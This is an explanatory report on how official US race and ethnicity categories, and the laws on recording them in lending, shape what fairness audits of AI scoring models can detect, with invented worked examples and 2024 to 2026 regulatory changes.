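# How Recorded Demographic Categories Limit Audits of AI Systems for Disparate Behavior

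## What a group-by-group audit measures

An audit for disparate behavior measures whether an AI system's decisions or errors differ between groups of people. Auditors test systems that screen job applicants, approve loans or select patients for extra care. Typically the system gives each person a score, a fixed threshold turns the score into a yes or a no, and the auditor computes statistics for each group from those decisions, as Zhang and Chu describe in *Same Model, Different People* (2026). Each person must first be assigned to a group, and most US audits use the federal government's race and ethnicity categories. Many organizations hold no such labels for the people they assess, so their auditors have to estimate each person's group from names and addresses or build test cases whose groups they already know.

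Take an invented lender that is trying out a new model. For a few months it lends to every applicant and only notes what the model would have decided, so it later learns who repaid, including the people the model would have refused. Fifteen rows of its file might look like this:

| Applicant | Model's decision | Outcome | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approve | Repaid | White |
| 2 | Approve | Repaid | White |
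| 3 | Approve | Defaulted | White |
| 4 | Refuse | Repaid | White |
| 5 | Refuse | Defaulted | White |
| 6 | Approve | Repaid | Korean |
| 7 | Approve | Repaid | Korean |
| 8 | Approve | Defaulted | Korean |
| 9 | Approve | Defaulted | Korean |
| 10 | Refuse | Defaulted | Korean |
| 11 | Approve | Repaid | Vietnamese |
| 12 | Approve | Repaid | Vietnamese |
| 13 | Refuse | Repaid | Vietnamese |
| 14 | Refuse | Repaid | Vietnamese |
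| 15 | Refuse | Defaulted | Vietnamese |

The model approves three of the five white applicants, four of the five Korean applicants and two of the five Vietnamese applicants. It refuses two of the four Vietnamese applicants who went on to repay and approves both Korean applicants who did.

Now delete the last column. An auditor can still see that the model approved nine people out of fifteen and turned away three of the nine who repaid, but has no way to find out whether those three had anything in common. Suppose instead that the lender keeps the column and writes "Asian" for both Korean and Vietnamese. The approval rate is then 60% for Asian applicants and 60% for white applicants. The model refuses a third of the people who repaid in each group, and approves half of the people who defaulted in each group. Every rate matches, and an auditor would correctly report no difference between white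 and Asian applicants. (Fifteen people are far too few for a real conclusion, but the arithmetic is the same with fifteen thousand.)

A disparity is the difference between two groups in a stated measure, such as the 40 percentage points between the Korean and Vietnamese approval rates in this file. A schema is the list of attributes a dataset records and the values each may take. In this file, "group" is an attribute with three possible values. "Asian" is a coarse group, and "Korean" is a granular group inside it. A schema can contain values that don't suit an audit. In the public US mortgage records that Zhang and Chu used, race can take the value "Joint", which describes an application whose applicant and co-applicant differ in race, rather than the race of either person.

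A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law restricts discrimination. An intersection is a group defined by two or more attributes, such as Black women. Intersections matter because a model's approval rates can be equal by race and by sex but still differ between intersections. Suppose a model receives 100 loan applications from each of four groups and approves 40 Black women, 60 Black men, 60 white women and 40 white men. The approval rate is 50% for each race and each sex, but it is 40% for Black women and 60% for white women.

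Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked for this kind of hidden harm in models trained on US census survey data. In 69.9% of cases where a fairness technique narrowed a race gap or a sex gap by at least one percentage point, the gap between intersections widened or accuracy dropped for the worst-served intersection. Much of this is noise. Rerunning an unadjusted model with a different random seed, which also changed the sampled rows, produced the same pattern 55.0% of the time.

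### The rates an auditor compares

Audits of this kind often use four measures. D stands for the decision (1 for approve, 0 for refuse), Y for the outcome (1 for repaid, 0 for defaulted), S for the model's estimate of the chance of repayment, and G for the group. P(X | Z) is the share of cases with X among the cases with Z.

- Selection rate: P(D = 1 | G = g), the share of group g that the model approves.
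- False negative rate: P(D = 0 | Y = 1, G = g), the share of those in group g who would repay that the model refuses.
- False positive rate: P(D = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of those in group g who would default that the model approves.
- Calibration: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s for every score s, so that the stated probabilities agree with the observed frequencies in every group.

"Positive" here means approval. Some lending audits instead count a predicted default as positive, which swaps the names of the two error rates, so it helps to check which convention an auditor used.

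Suppose the lender's full trial covered 1,000 white and 500 Black applicants, with these invented counts:

| | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid | 680 | 245 |
| Approved, defaulted | 60 | 30 |
| Refused, repaid | 120 | 105 |
| Refused, defaulted | 140 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

The selection rate is (680 + 60) / 1,000 = 74% for white applicants and (245 + 30) / 500 = 55% for Black applicants, a disparity of 19 percentage points. The false negative rate is 120 / 800 = 15% for white applicants and 105 / 350 = 30% for Black applicants. Among applicants who would have repaid, Black applicants are therefore twice as likely to be turned away as white applicants. The false positive rate is 30% for white applicants and 20% for Black applicants, so the model also approves a larger share of the white applicants who default. With more than two groups, Tomar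 calculates the disparity as the highest rate minus the lowest.

These measures are not interchangeable. In the invented trial, 80% of white applicants and 70% of Black applicants repaid. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would make no errors in either group, but its selection rates would still differ by 10 percentage points. A gap in selection rates can therefore reflect the model's mistakes, differences between the groups, or both. The false negative rate isolates one type of mistake, but calculating it requires knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid. Lenders normally lack this information because they don't lend to the people they refuse.

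A real audit shows both problems. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) obtained records of 79,251 personal loans that a large US online platform funded in 2019, along with the variables its model had used. They had repayment histories only for funded loans. A second set of 125,345 applications included refusals but no repayment data, so they concentrated on loan pricing and calibration. Because the platform withheld its own risk score, they trained a substitute model on the same variables, which excluded race and gender, and compared its predicted default rates with actual default rates.

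The substitute was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers, but it underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's profits fit this pattern. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, against 8.3% to 8.8% for the other three groups, and loans to men returned 8.3%, against 9.1% for women. Black borrowers and men therefore paid less than their risk implied, which a comparison of approval rates could not have revealed. When Coots and colleagues added race and gender to the model, the calibration errors disappeared, and the estimated approval rate for Black applicants fell by three percentage points. An auditor who reports a disparity therefore has to specify which measure it refers to.

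### What the law asks about a disparity

US law distinguishes two theories of discrimination. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating somebody worse because of race, sex or another protected attribute. Under disparate impact, a neutral policy can be unlawful if it harms one group disproportionately and without justification, regardless of intent. A statistical gap alone does not establish disparate-impact liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *What Is Disparate-Impact Discrimination?* (2025). A plaintiff must show that a specific policy caused the gap, and the defendant may then justify the policy.

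Employment regulators generally look for a selection rate below 80% of the most-selected group's rate. The invented lender would fall below that threshold, since 55 / 74 is about 74%. It is disputed whether the impact theory applies to lending at all. Coots and colleagues write that US courts have read it into the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law against discrimination in credit. The US Justice Department took the opposite view in June 2026. Its Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) that the Act covers only intentional discrimination. The office accepted that the Supreme Court has recognized disparate impact under the main employment, age discrimination and housing statutes.

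### Three kinds of label

Each label in the group column is self-reported, perceived, or inferred. A self-reported label comes from the person it describes, a perceived label comes from an observer, such as a police officer or an interviewer, and an inferred label is calculated from other data.

Auditors do not always know how the people in their data were assigned to demographic categories. The best-known dispute about algorithmic fairness concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that its errors differed between Black and white defendants. They took race from the records of Broward County, Florida, which sorted defendants into six categories. Hanna, Denton and colleagues asked one of the journalists how the county had assigned defendants to these categories, and he did not know (*Towards a Critical Race Methodology in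 Algorithmic Fairness*, 2019).

This matters because different labels suit different questions. Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme by the sociologist Wendy Roth, which pairs each way of measuring race with the outcomes it can help explain. The box a person ticks on a form suits population statistics and rates of disease. The race that others see suits studies of discrimination, including racial profiling. (Roth also lists the race a person believes others see, which suits studies of perceived discrimination.)

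Traffic stops give the clearest evidence that perceived race has effects of its own. In *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race*, Gera and Pierson (2024) tracked individual drivers through state patrol records from Arizona, Colorado and Texas. All three patrols confirmed that officers record the race they perceive. Among drivers stopped more than once, 9% had different recorded races at different stops. The main analysis covered 54,170 drivers recorded as white at one stop and Hispanic at another. The same driver was 0.4 percentage points more likely to be searched when recorded as Hispanic, against an average search rate of 1.7%. The estimate was similar after adjustment for place, time and officer. Some officers may have decided on a driver's race only after deciding to search, though Gera and Pierson think this less likely and would also count it as bias. Self-reported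 race would not have worked for this test because it would usually have stayed the same from one stop to the next.

Perceived race is less obviously relevant to the lending platform, which approved and priced loans with no human involved. It could matter there only indirectly, if the model learned from records that reflect how people treated one another.

Self-report is the standard for most official comparisons. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB, 2024) tells federal agencies to collect race and ethnicity this way wherever possible, and requires disclosure when a statistical survey has not done so. Most of the public comments it received on the subject leaned toward banning the collection of data reported by anyone else. Some commenters objected that observers' records help answer different questions, such as whether people face discrimination because of how they look, and are not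 necessarily less valuable.

Survey evidence supports those commenters. In *A Roadmap for Inequality Research*, Williams-Baron and Saperstein (2026) used a long-running US survey of 12,686 people that recorded their self-identified race and, over 17 rounds, the race interviewers observed. They tested how well each version accounted for differences in wages, salary, unemployment, depression and school discipline. No version performed best for every outcome, and observed race added information to self-identification. Only the variable recommended by the survey's own guide consistently performed poorly. Its makers had combined an observer's impression with the father's race, the language spoken at home and a list of Spanish surnames, and had told interviewers to code Filipinos as Hispanic.

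Auditors use inferred labels when people haven't reported their own demographic category and no observer has recorded one. Coots and colleagues used labels inferred by the platform, which had estimated each borrower's race from surname and address with a method called BISG, and gender from first names. Such estimates can support statements about large groups, but they are weak evidence about any one person. Coots and colleagues warn that the true disparities may be larger than the ones they measured.

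### Where a label can fail

A group label can have four problems before an auditor computes anything. The organization may never have collected it. US lenders, for example, generally may not ask for an applicant's race outside mortgage lending (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026, *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*). The label may be too coarse, like "Asian" in the invented file. It may be blank because the person declined to answer, or it may be wrong, as when two officers record different races for the same driver.

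Finally, somebody may have inferred a person's recorded category wrongly. Xin and colleagues show that when a calculation puts people in the wrong groups, each group's estimated effect mixes the true effects of several groups, which tends to make the estimates more similar. In *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that errors in inferred race shrank the measured racial gap in small business loan approvals by 43%.

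Any of these failures can be invisible in the finished report. An auditor with no labels reports nothing about groups, and one with coarse or mistaken labels may report a small gap or none. A finding of no disparity therefore applies only to the groups compared, as they were labeled. The model's decisions on the fifteen applicants above show no disparity between white and Asian applicants, but they do show one between Korean and Vietnamese applicants.

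## How official racial and ethnic categories are drawn and redrawn

Most US audits use the federal racial and ethnic categories in Statistical Policy Directive 15, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 1977 and revised in 1997 and 2024. Federal agencies do not have to collect data on race and ethnicity, but those that do must use at least the directive's minimum categories, including in the civil rights reports they require from companies. School registration forms and mortgage applications also use the categories, according to OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997).

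OMB developed the standard largely because new civil rights laws made agencies responsible for monitoring housing, education and employment, and the agencies needed comparable data. In both revisions, OMB described the categories as social and political constructs with no scientific or biological basis. It settled each version by weighing what agencies needed, what people would recognize on a form, and what the affected groups asked for.

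### Three versions of the standard

The United States has counted people by race since its first census in 1790, when the categories included free white males, free white females, all other free persons, and slaves (Mandapat, 2025, *Counting Race*). The 1977 federal standard had four races: American Indian or Alaskan Native, Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, and White. A separate item covered Hispanic origin, which the government treated as an ethnicity that people of any race could have. The standard allowed only one race per person. For someone of mixed origin, agencies had to report the category that best matched how the person's community saw them, so a label that looked self-reported could instead reflect other people's perception.

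One of the two main changes in the 1997 revision let people choose more than one race, though OMB declined to add a "multiracial" box. Most commenters supported this approach, including many advocacy groups that had earlier wanted the box. American Indian tribal governments opposed it, and some civil rights organizations withheld support until they knew how agencies would count people who chose several races.

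OMB also split "Asian or Pacific Islander" into "Asian" and "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander," which became the fifth racial category. The committee advising OMB had recommended keeping Native Hawaiians in the combined category and adding no new ones, so commenters did not see a separate category as an option. About 7,000 people instead sent preprinted postcards asking OMB to move Native Hawaiians into the American Indian category, arguing that they too were an indigenous people. Tribal governments objected because they considered that category's data essential for running federal programs for American Indians.

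In 2024 OMB merged the race and Hispanic questions into one: "What is your race and/or ethnicity?" People can select one or more of seven minimum categories: White, Black or African American, Asian, Hispanic or Latino, American Indian or Alaska Native, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, and the new Middle Eastern or North African (MENA). Until then, the definition of White included people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa.

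The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also made detailed answers the default. A form that follows the 2024 standard in full has separate boxes for Korean and Vietnamese, which would preserve the difference that "Asian" hid in the hypothetical lender's file. For most categories, OMB limited the boxes to the six largest groups in the 2020 census because small samples give imprecise results and make individuals easier to identify. Hmong and Pakistani people must write in their answer or tick "Another group." Agencies can also request an exemption that would let them collect only the seven minimum categories.

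A hypothetical woman has a Lebanese mother and a Black Dominican father. She identifies as Lebanese, Black and Dominican, and answers each form as fully as it allows.

| Standard | What her record contains |
|---|---|
| 1977 | Race: Black. Hispanic origin: yes |
| 1997 | Race: Black and White. Hispanic or Latino: yes |
| 2024 | Black or African American; Hispanic or Latino (Dominican); Middle Eastern or North African (Lebanese) |

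Her 1977 entry could equally have been White, depending on how her community saw her. In 1997 she needs the White box to record her Lebanese side, but in 2024 she doesn't. An auditor comparing records from different years would see her recorded race change twice, although her ancestry stayed the same.

### How answers become groups

To calculate a rate for each group, somebody has to decide which group or groups this woman belongs to. The 2024 standard encourages agencies to use one or more of three methods. An agency can count her in every category she selected, which puts her under Black, Hispanic and MENA and makes the percentages add up to more than 100. It can report common combinations separately, but hers is unusual and would probably end up in a residual group. Or it can put everybody who selected more than one category into a single "Multiracial and/or Multiethnic" group. OMB tells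 agencies not to use the third method on its own, because it could absorb over half of the people who identify as American Indian or Alaska Native, or as Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

In practice, most civil rights reporting has counted anyone who reports being Hispanic only as Hispanic, whatever race they also report. The 2024 standard rules this out by requiring agencies to treat all seven categories the same way within a table.

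How an audit counts multiracial people can determine whether it raises a warning. Suppose a model screens 280 job applicants and selects 126 of the 180 who are only white, 44 of the 80 who are only Black, and 14 of the 20 who are both. If the audit excludes the applicants who are both, the selection rates are 70% for white and 55% for Black applicants, a ratio of 79%. If it counts them in both groups, the white rate stays at 70% (140 of 200) but the Black rate rises to 58% (58 of 100), a ratio of 83%. Only the first ratio falls below the regulators' 80% threshold, even though the model's decisions are the same.

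The Census Bureau assigns a numeric code to each written answer, and a code list determines which category the answer falls under. Changes to this process can alter a country's apparent makeup. The number of Americans reporting two or more races rose from 9 million (2.9%) in 2010 to 33.8 million (10.2%) in 2020, as Contreras (2026) reports in *Fight over race questions intensifies ahead of 2030 Census deadline*. The Bureau attributes a substantial share of the increase to improvements in question design, coding and processing, and some to demographic change. In *The Multiracial Complication* (2024), the sociologists Paul Starr and Christina Pao called the increase largely fictitious. They argued that the Bureau had counted people as multiracial when they ticked one race and then wrote in an ancestry or national origin that the Bureau associated with another.

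Small changes in wording also affect how people answer. OMB's advisers wanted to add the sentence "Note, you may report more than one group" to the instructions. When researchers tested the sentence, noticeably fewer people gave multiple answers, so OMB left it out.

### "Some other race" and Afro-Latinos

The strongest evidence for merging the race and ethnicity questions came from people who could not find a race category that fit them. In the 2020 census, 43.5% of those who identified as Hispanic or Latino, over 23 million people, either reported no race or were classified as "Some other race" alone. (Congress requires the census and the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's large, continuous sample survey, to offer "Some other race" as an answer, but other federal forms are generally not allowed to.) An auditor with data like this knows that these people are Hispanic but has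 no usable race for them.

In 2015 the Census Bureau tested alternative questions on a sample of 1.2 million homes and conducted about 75,000 follow-up interviews to learn how people preferred to identify. A combined race and ethnicity question sharply reduced the number of Latinos choosing "Some other race," because people who consider "Latino" their race could select it alone.

Critics of merging the race and ethnicity questions worried that some people, such as a Black Dominican, would select only "Hispanic or Latino" and so disappear from the count of Black Americans. The separate race question on the old form at least prompted everyone to consider whether they were Black. The critics also thought that merging the questions confused race with ethnicity and implied that Hispanic was a race.

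In the 2015 test, estimates of the Afro-Latino population did not differ significantly between the two formats, though the estimate was slightly higher when the combined question included detailed boxes and space to write. In separate interviews, however, about half of the Afro-Latino participants selected only "Hispanic or Latino" on the combined question, although they had selected both that and "Black or African American" when they signed up. These findings are compatible because the test compared the two forms only with each other and could not detect people whom both forms missed, whereas the interview participants were already known to identify with both groups.

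On balance, the test is good evidence that the combined question does not worsen the Afro-Latino count, as long as the form asks for detail. It is much weaker evidence for a short form with only seven boxes. OMB adopted the combined question and made Afro-Latino responses a priority for further research. The separate race question was also less useful for audits than it appeared, because most civil rights reports discarded the race of Hispanic people.

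### Where the Middle East and North Africa begin and end

Under the 1997 standard, a Lebanese or Iranian applicant counts as White. An audit that uses this standard can't compare these applicants with other White applicants. Any unfavorable treatment of them also lowers the White group's average, which makes gaps with other groups look smaller. Nearly all the public comments supported a separate Middle Eastern and North African category, and many people said that "White" did not describe their lives. A few objected that some people from the region consider themselves White.

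Deciding who belongs in the Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) category is harder. OMB considered the category in 1997 but postponed a decision because the public could not agree whether shared language or geography should define it. In 2023, many commenters asked OMB to include Armenians, Somalis and Sudanese people. Few members of these groups had chosen MENA when the 2015 test offered it: 12.6% of Armenians, 8.0% of Sudanese respondents and no Somali respondents. Most Armenians (79.0%) chose White, and most Sudanese respondents (87.2%) chose Black. OMB left all three groups out of the category's examples and called for more research, although anyone can still select MENA.

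Estimates of the Middle Eastern or North African (MENA) population depend heavily on the definition used. *How Many People in the U.S. Are Middle Eastern or North African?* (Meguerditchian, 2026, Pew Research Center) estimates the 2024 population at 3.1 million from reported ancestry alone. Adding birthplace, language, family relationships and race raises the estimate to 5.2 million, about two-thirds more. The larger figure includes people who did not write an ancestry on the survey, but it also assigns an identity that some of them might reject. Self-reported answers to a MENA checkbox could produce a different number.

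### People whose answers change

Even when the form stays the same, some people answer differently the next time. In *America's Churning Races* (2017), Carolyn Liebler and colleagues linked the 2000 and 2010 census responses of 162 million people. About 6% (9.8 million) had a different race or Hispanic origin response in 2010. Responses were fairly stable among non-Hispanic people who had reported only white, Black or Asian. They changed much more often among American Indians, Pacific Islanders, people who reported several races, and Hispanic people who reported a race.

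Much of this movement doesn't show up in the published totals, because many groups gained about as many people as they lost. Some answers may have changed by mistake, or because a different member of the household filled in the form. Others may have changed because people came to see themselves differently, in which case neither answer is wrong. An auditor usually has one answer per person, often several years old. That matters little when comparing white and Black applicants, but a measured rate for American Indian applicants could depend on when the organization collected its data.

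### Does counting people by race entrench race?

Governments count people by race partly to find out whether institutions treat them equally, but the categories can also shape the people they describe. The philosopher Ian Hacking argued in *Making Up People* (1986) that creating a new official kind of person can change how people see themselves and what they can become. He later described a loop in which people react to a classification and their reactions force officials to change it. The history of Directive 15 fits this description, since many Latinos would not choose among the races the government offered and OMB eventually redesigned the question.

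*Sorting Things Out* (1999), by Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star, includes a study of racial classification under apartheid. South African officials gave each person a race that determined where they could live and whom they could marry, and sometimes put members of the same family in different groups. The book argues that a classification becomes harder to notice, and therefore to challenge, once people have built it into forms and databases. A race column in an employer's software could have the same effect, and could prompt managers to think about their staff in racial terms for the first time.

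The argument for recording race and ethnicity is that people discriminate whether or not official forms include these categories. The officers in Gera and Pierson's study searched the same drivers slightly more often when they recorded them as Hispanic. Deleting that field would not have changed the officers' perceptions, but it would have removed the means of detecting the difference. South Africa still collects statistics using apartheid's four main population groups to measure how unequal their circumstances remain. Hacking's argument is a good reason to revise categories and avoid treating them as natural, but a weaker reason to stop recording them where people already discriminate.

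France has largely chosen not to record race or ethnicity. In 2007 its Constitutional Council ruled that studies of diversity may use objective data but may not rest on ethnic origin or race. Researchers commonly use the birthplace and nationality of people and their parents instead. This works reasonably well for the children of immigrants, but it usually doesn't identify people from minority groups who were born in France to French-born parents, even if employers still treat them differently because of their names or skin color.

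India's census last published a full count of castes in 1931. Since independence it has recorded caste only for Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with constitutional protections, but in April 2025 the government decided to record everyone's caste in the next census, scheduled for 2027. A national survey in 2011 let people name their own caste and produced about 4.6 million different names, compared with 4,147 castes in the 1931 census. Officials will have to merge most of these names before anyone can use them, and will face the same disputes over boundaries that the US Office of Management and Budget faces with racial and ethnic categories.

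### The American categories in 2026

The 2024 standard is still in force, but the Trump administration is reconsidering it. In September 2025, OMB announced a six-month extension of the deadline for agencies to comply, from March 28 to September 28, 2029. It said the revisions "continue to be in effect," as Connecticut Public (2025) reported, and the chief US statistician said agencies would have more time "while we review." OMB has also twice postponed the agencies' public plans for adopting the standard.

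In May 2026 the Census Bureau dropped its plan to use the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey, citing the latest of these postponements, according to Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census*. The League of Women Voters argued that the Bureau's own research supported going ahead. A trial run for the 2030 census, completed in August 2026, used the 2020 questions. But some agencies have already switched to the new format, so an auditor who combines their records with older ones may find Lebanese people under MENA in one file and under White in another.

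In September 2026, the Census Bureau proposed a more drastic change, which was to stop asking about race and ethnicity in the 2030 census, for the first time since 1790. In *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), the Bureau argues that the Constitution's only purpose for the census is to divide House seats among the states. It says this process should be "colorblind" apart from an element of allegiance, without distortion from questions about "immaterial personal characteristics, such as race." Schneider (2026) reports in *Millions wouldn't be counted and race & ethnicity data wouldn't be gathered* that officials also contend the questions put people's privacy at risk and that removing them would improve response rates. Schneider adds that, a few months earlier, the same administration had banned the privacy protections used in the 2020 census.

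Even if the American Community Survey continued to ask about race, that would not be enough, Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, said in Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions* (2026). She said the survey's racial data lack the fine detail needed to enforce civil rights laws, and that it and other surveys depend on the census as a benchmark. The Insights Association's *Proposal to End Race and Ethnicity Data in 2030 Census* (2026) makes a similar case on behalf of market researchers.

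Public health researchers would also lose the population totals they need to compare death rates between groups. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) gives the example of heart disease. Adjusted for the size and age of each population, its death rate is 21% higher among Black Americans than among white Americans. The counts alone, about 520,000 white and 85,000 Black deaths in 2023, make it look like mainly a white problem.

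The Bureau's argument rests on what the Constitution requires of the census, while its critics mostly point to the country's other uses for it. Both can be right, so the dispute is over whether those other uses justify a longer form. The Bureau could test the claim about response rates by sending short and long forms to random samples of households and comparing the results.

The loss would affect auditors who need population figures for comparison and those who infer race with methods such as BISG, which rely on census counts. It would not immediately affect an audit of a lender's own applicants, because the lender's file contains the number of applicants and the number approved in each group.

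The proposal also leaves open who would decide a person's race. The Bureau already combines government and other records to assign race when it works with administrative data, and it could use such records in 2030. Contreras notes that the Bureau has not explained whether race assigned this way would replace people's own answers. If it did, the national benchmark for self-reported race would include labels that officials had copied from records or inferred.

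The comment period closed on November 2, 2026, after an extension. By late October the public had submitted more than 108,000 comments, according to an advocacy group. An outside analysis of 52,424 published comments found that 86% opposed the overall proposal, which also covers who counts as a resident, but commenters are not a representative sample of the public. Dropping the race questions was still a proposal on November 12, when Grossi (2026), in *Commentary Warns Census Race Question Removal Could Create Data Gap*, described Starr's objections to it. The administration is due to send Congress its planned census topics by April 1, 2027. Congress has the final say over the census, and a new president could reverse the decision in 2029.

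### How official categories reach AI research

Researchers who test AI systems for fairness often take their racial categories from whatever dataset they use. The Adult dataset, a popular benchmark for predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, comes from a 1994 federal survey. Its race column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. These are essentially the federal categories set in 1977. Researchers who use the dataset today can't separate Native Hawaiians from Asians or identify anyone with more than one race, and they have no column for Hispanic origin.

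*An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (2023), by Amina Abdu, Irene Pasquetto and Abigail Jacobs, examined 60 papers published between 2018 and 2020 at one leading conference on algorithmic fairness. The papers' racial categories often resembled those in US law, but the habits and values of computer science influenced them just as much. Some papers used inconsistent ideas of race within a single analysis. Few papers described how their categories were chosen, and even fewer justified the choice. Practice may have improved since 2020.

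Hanna and colleagues trace the problem to fairness methods, which typically treat race as a fixed property of each person, like a date of birth, and then compare the resulting groups. They argue that race is better understood as a product of institutions and social relations, and that treating it as a personal attribute draws attention away from the institutions that produced the inequality. For example, a model that predicts loan defaults might have similar error rates for Black and white applicants while relying on credit histories shaped by past discrimination.

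An auditor still has to put people into groups to compare false negative rates. Hanna and colleagues' criticism is easier to apply to the choice of groups: where the categories came from, who assigned them, and whether they suit the harm under investigation. A file that follows the 1997 standard is a poor choice for auditing a hiring model that may penalize Arabic names, however accurately people filled it in, because it records most of the applicants at risk as White.

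## Which attributes organisations may or must record

Whether an organization records race often depends on which law covers the decision. A US bank must record a mortgage applicant's race but generally may not ask for it when the same person wants a car loan. In the European Union, data protection law prohibits recording ethnicity unless an exception applies. Many of these rules predate the use of AI models by lenders and employers, but they still determine which groups an auditor can compare.

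### Mortgages and other credit

The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires US mortgage lenders to report their applications to the government, and since 1990 the reports have included each applicant's race and sex. Applicants can decline to answer. If they decline in person, the lender's employee must record their race, ethnicity and sex from appearance or surname and note that the information was collected this way. If they decline online or by mail, the field can stay blank. The same column therefore mixes self-reported and perceived labels, though the employee's note lets an auditor separate them. Since 2018 applicants have also been able to choose detailed groups such as Korean or Vietnamese, but employees recording what they perceive use only the broad categories.

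Regulators publish an edited version of these records. It includes the lender's decision, the loan amount, the applicant's income and usually the price of the loan, but leaves out credit scores. It also contains no repayment data, so an auditor can compare approval rates but not false negative rates or calibration. Regulators examine additional information before deciding whether a lender has broken the law.

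Most other consumer credit falls under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender generally may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex, on the theory that it can't misuse information it doesn't have. The Federal Reserve Board, which was responsible for the regulation at the time, considered lifting the ban in 2003 but kept it, partly because it feared that some lenders would use the answers to discriminate.

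Lenders may ask these questions as part of a self-test of their own compliance. They must tell applicants that answering is optional and explain why they are asking. Congress encouraged such tests in 1996 by letting lenders keep the results confidential if they correct any likely violations. Without a self-test, a lender or regulator has to infer race. The personal loan platform studied by Coots and colleagues did this, as did regulators in their 2013 case against the car lender Ally.

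Suppose a Korean American bakery owner applies to one large bank for three loans and answers every question the bank may ask.

| Loan | Race in the bank's file | What an auditor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Asian, Korean | Approval rates and prices for Korean and Vietnamese applicants |
| Small business loan, from 2028 | Asian | Approval rates for Asian and white owners |
| Car loan | Blank | Nothing by race, unless someone infers it |

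### The April 2026 rule on disparate impact

In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes Regulation B for most lenders, kept the ban on asking applicants about attributes such as race but removed one of the main reasons for measuring disparities. The regulation had recognized disparate impact since 1977 as the "effects test." The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deleted the test and added a statement that the Act does not recognize it. The change took effect on July 21, 2026, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Lenders still may not use neutral criteria as intentional proxies for race or another protected attribute. But on the Bureau's reading, a lender whose model unintentionally refuses more Black applicants does not violate the Act, even if the lender could easily have avoided the gap.

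The Bureau argues mainly from the statute's wording. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an antidiscrimination law covers disparate impact when its text refers to the consequences of actions and when this interpretation fits the law's purpose. The Fair Housing Act, for example, makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, which the Bureau reads as referring to motive. The Federal Reserve Board had based the effects test on congressional reports, which the Bureau considers too weak to override the text. The Bureau also worries that fear of liability leads lenders to consider race when they design policies and discourages them from trying cheaper or more innovative ones.

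Critics reply that the Supreme Court used "on the basis of" when it established disparate impact in employment law in 1971, three years before Congress passed the credit law. They add that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that violations can be unintentional.

The 2015 decision also applied disparate impact to the Fair Housing Act's section on real estate loans. This is harder for the Bureau to explain, because that section has no wording about effects and closely resembles the credit law. The Bureau answers that the Court barely explained this step, and relies instead on a 1979 case in which the Court drew on nearby language about effects. The credit law has no such language. The distinction is plausible, but the question remains open. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the credit law covers disparate impact,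 and one federal appeals court has held that it does.

In *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, the National Consumer Law Center argues that the Bureau has abandoned 50 years of consistent authority. The National Fair Housing Alliance is challenging the rule in federal court. Most of the roughly 64,500 public comments opposed the proposal. Akinwumi (2026), who works for the Alliance, used four language models to classify 702 substantive letters and found that 93% to 96% opposed the proposal's main provisions.

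Lenders still have reasons to measure disparities. The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and some states, including California, Massachusetts and New Jersey, have strict laws of their own, as American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid $2.5 million to settle claims by Massachusetts' attorney general, who alleged among other things that its AI underwriting model had a disparate impact on Black and Hispanic applicants. Some of the new rule's supporters asked the Bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race, because they would still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. One anonymous commenter expected banks' compliance programs to change very little. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, reported that the Bureau said it lacked the data to estimate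 how much the rule would save lenders.

The rule also removes one way lenders could learn an applicant's race. Regulation B had let for-profit lenders run special credit programs for disadvantaged groups and ask applicants whether they belonged to them. These programs may no longer select people by race, color, national origin or sex.

### The May 2026 rule on small business loans

Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010, requires lenders to collect the race, ethnicity and sex of small business owners. Congress wanted the data to help enforce fair lending laws and to show where businesses lacked credit. Applicants may refuse to answer. No lender has had to comply so far, because the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did not finish its rule until 2023 and then postponed it several times while banks challenged it in court. In May 2026 the Bureau narrowed the rule and moved the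 deadline to January 1, 2028.

The CFPB's 2023 rule on small business credit data required lenders to offer applicants detailed racial and ethnic categories. The new rule drops that requirement, according to Moore & Van Allen's *CFPB Scales Back the Small Business Credit Data Collection Rule*, so Korean and Vietnamese owners will both be recorded as "Asian." OMB's 2024 standard, by contrast, made detailed answers the default on federal forms.

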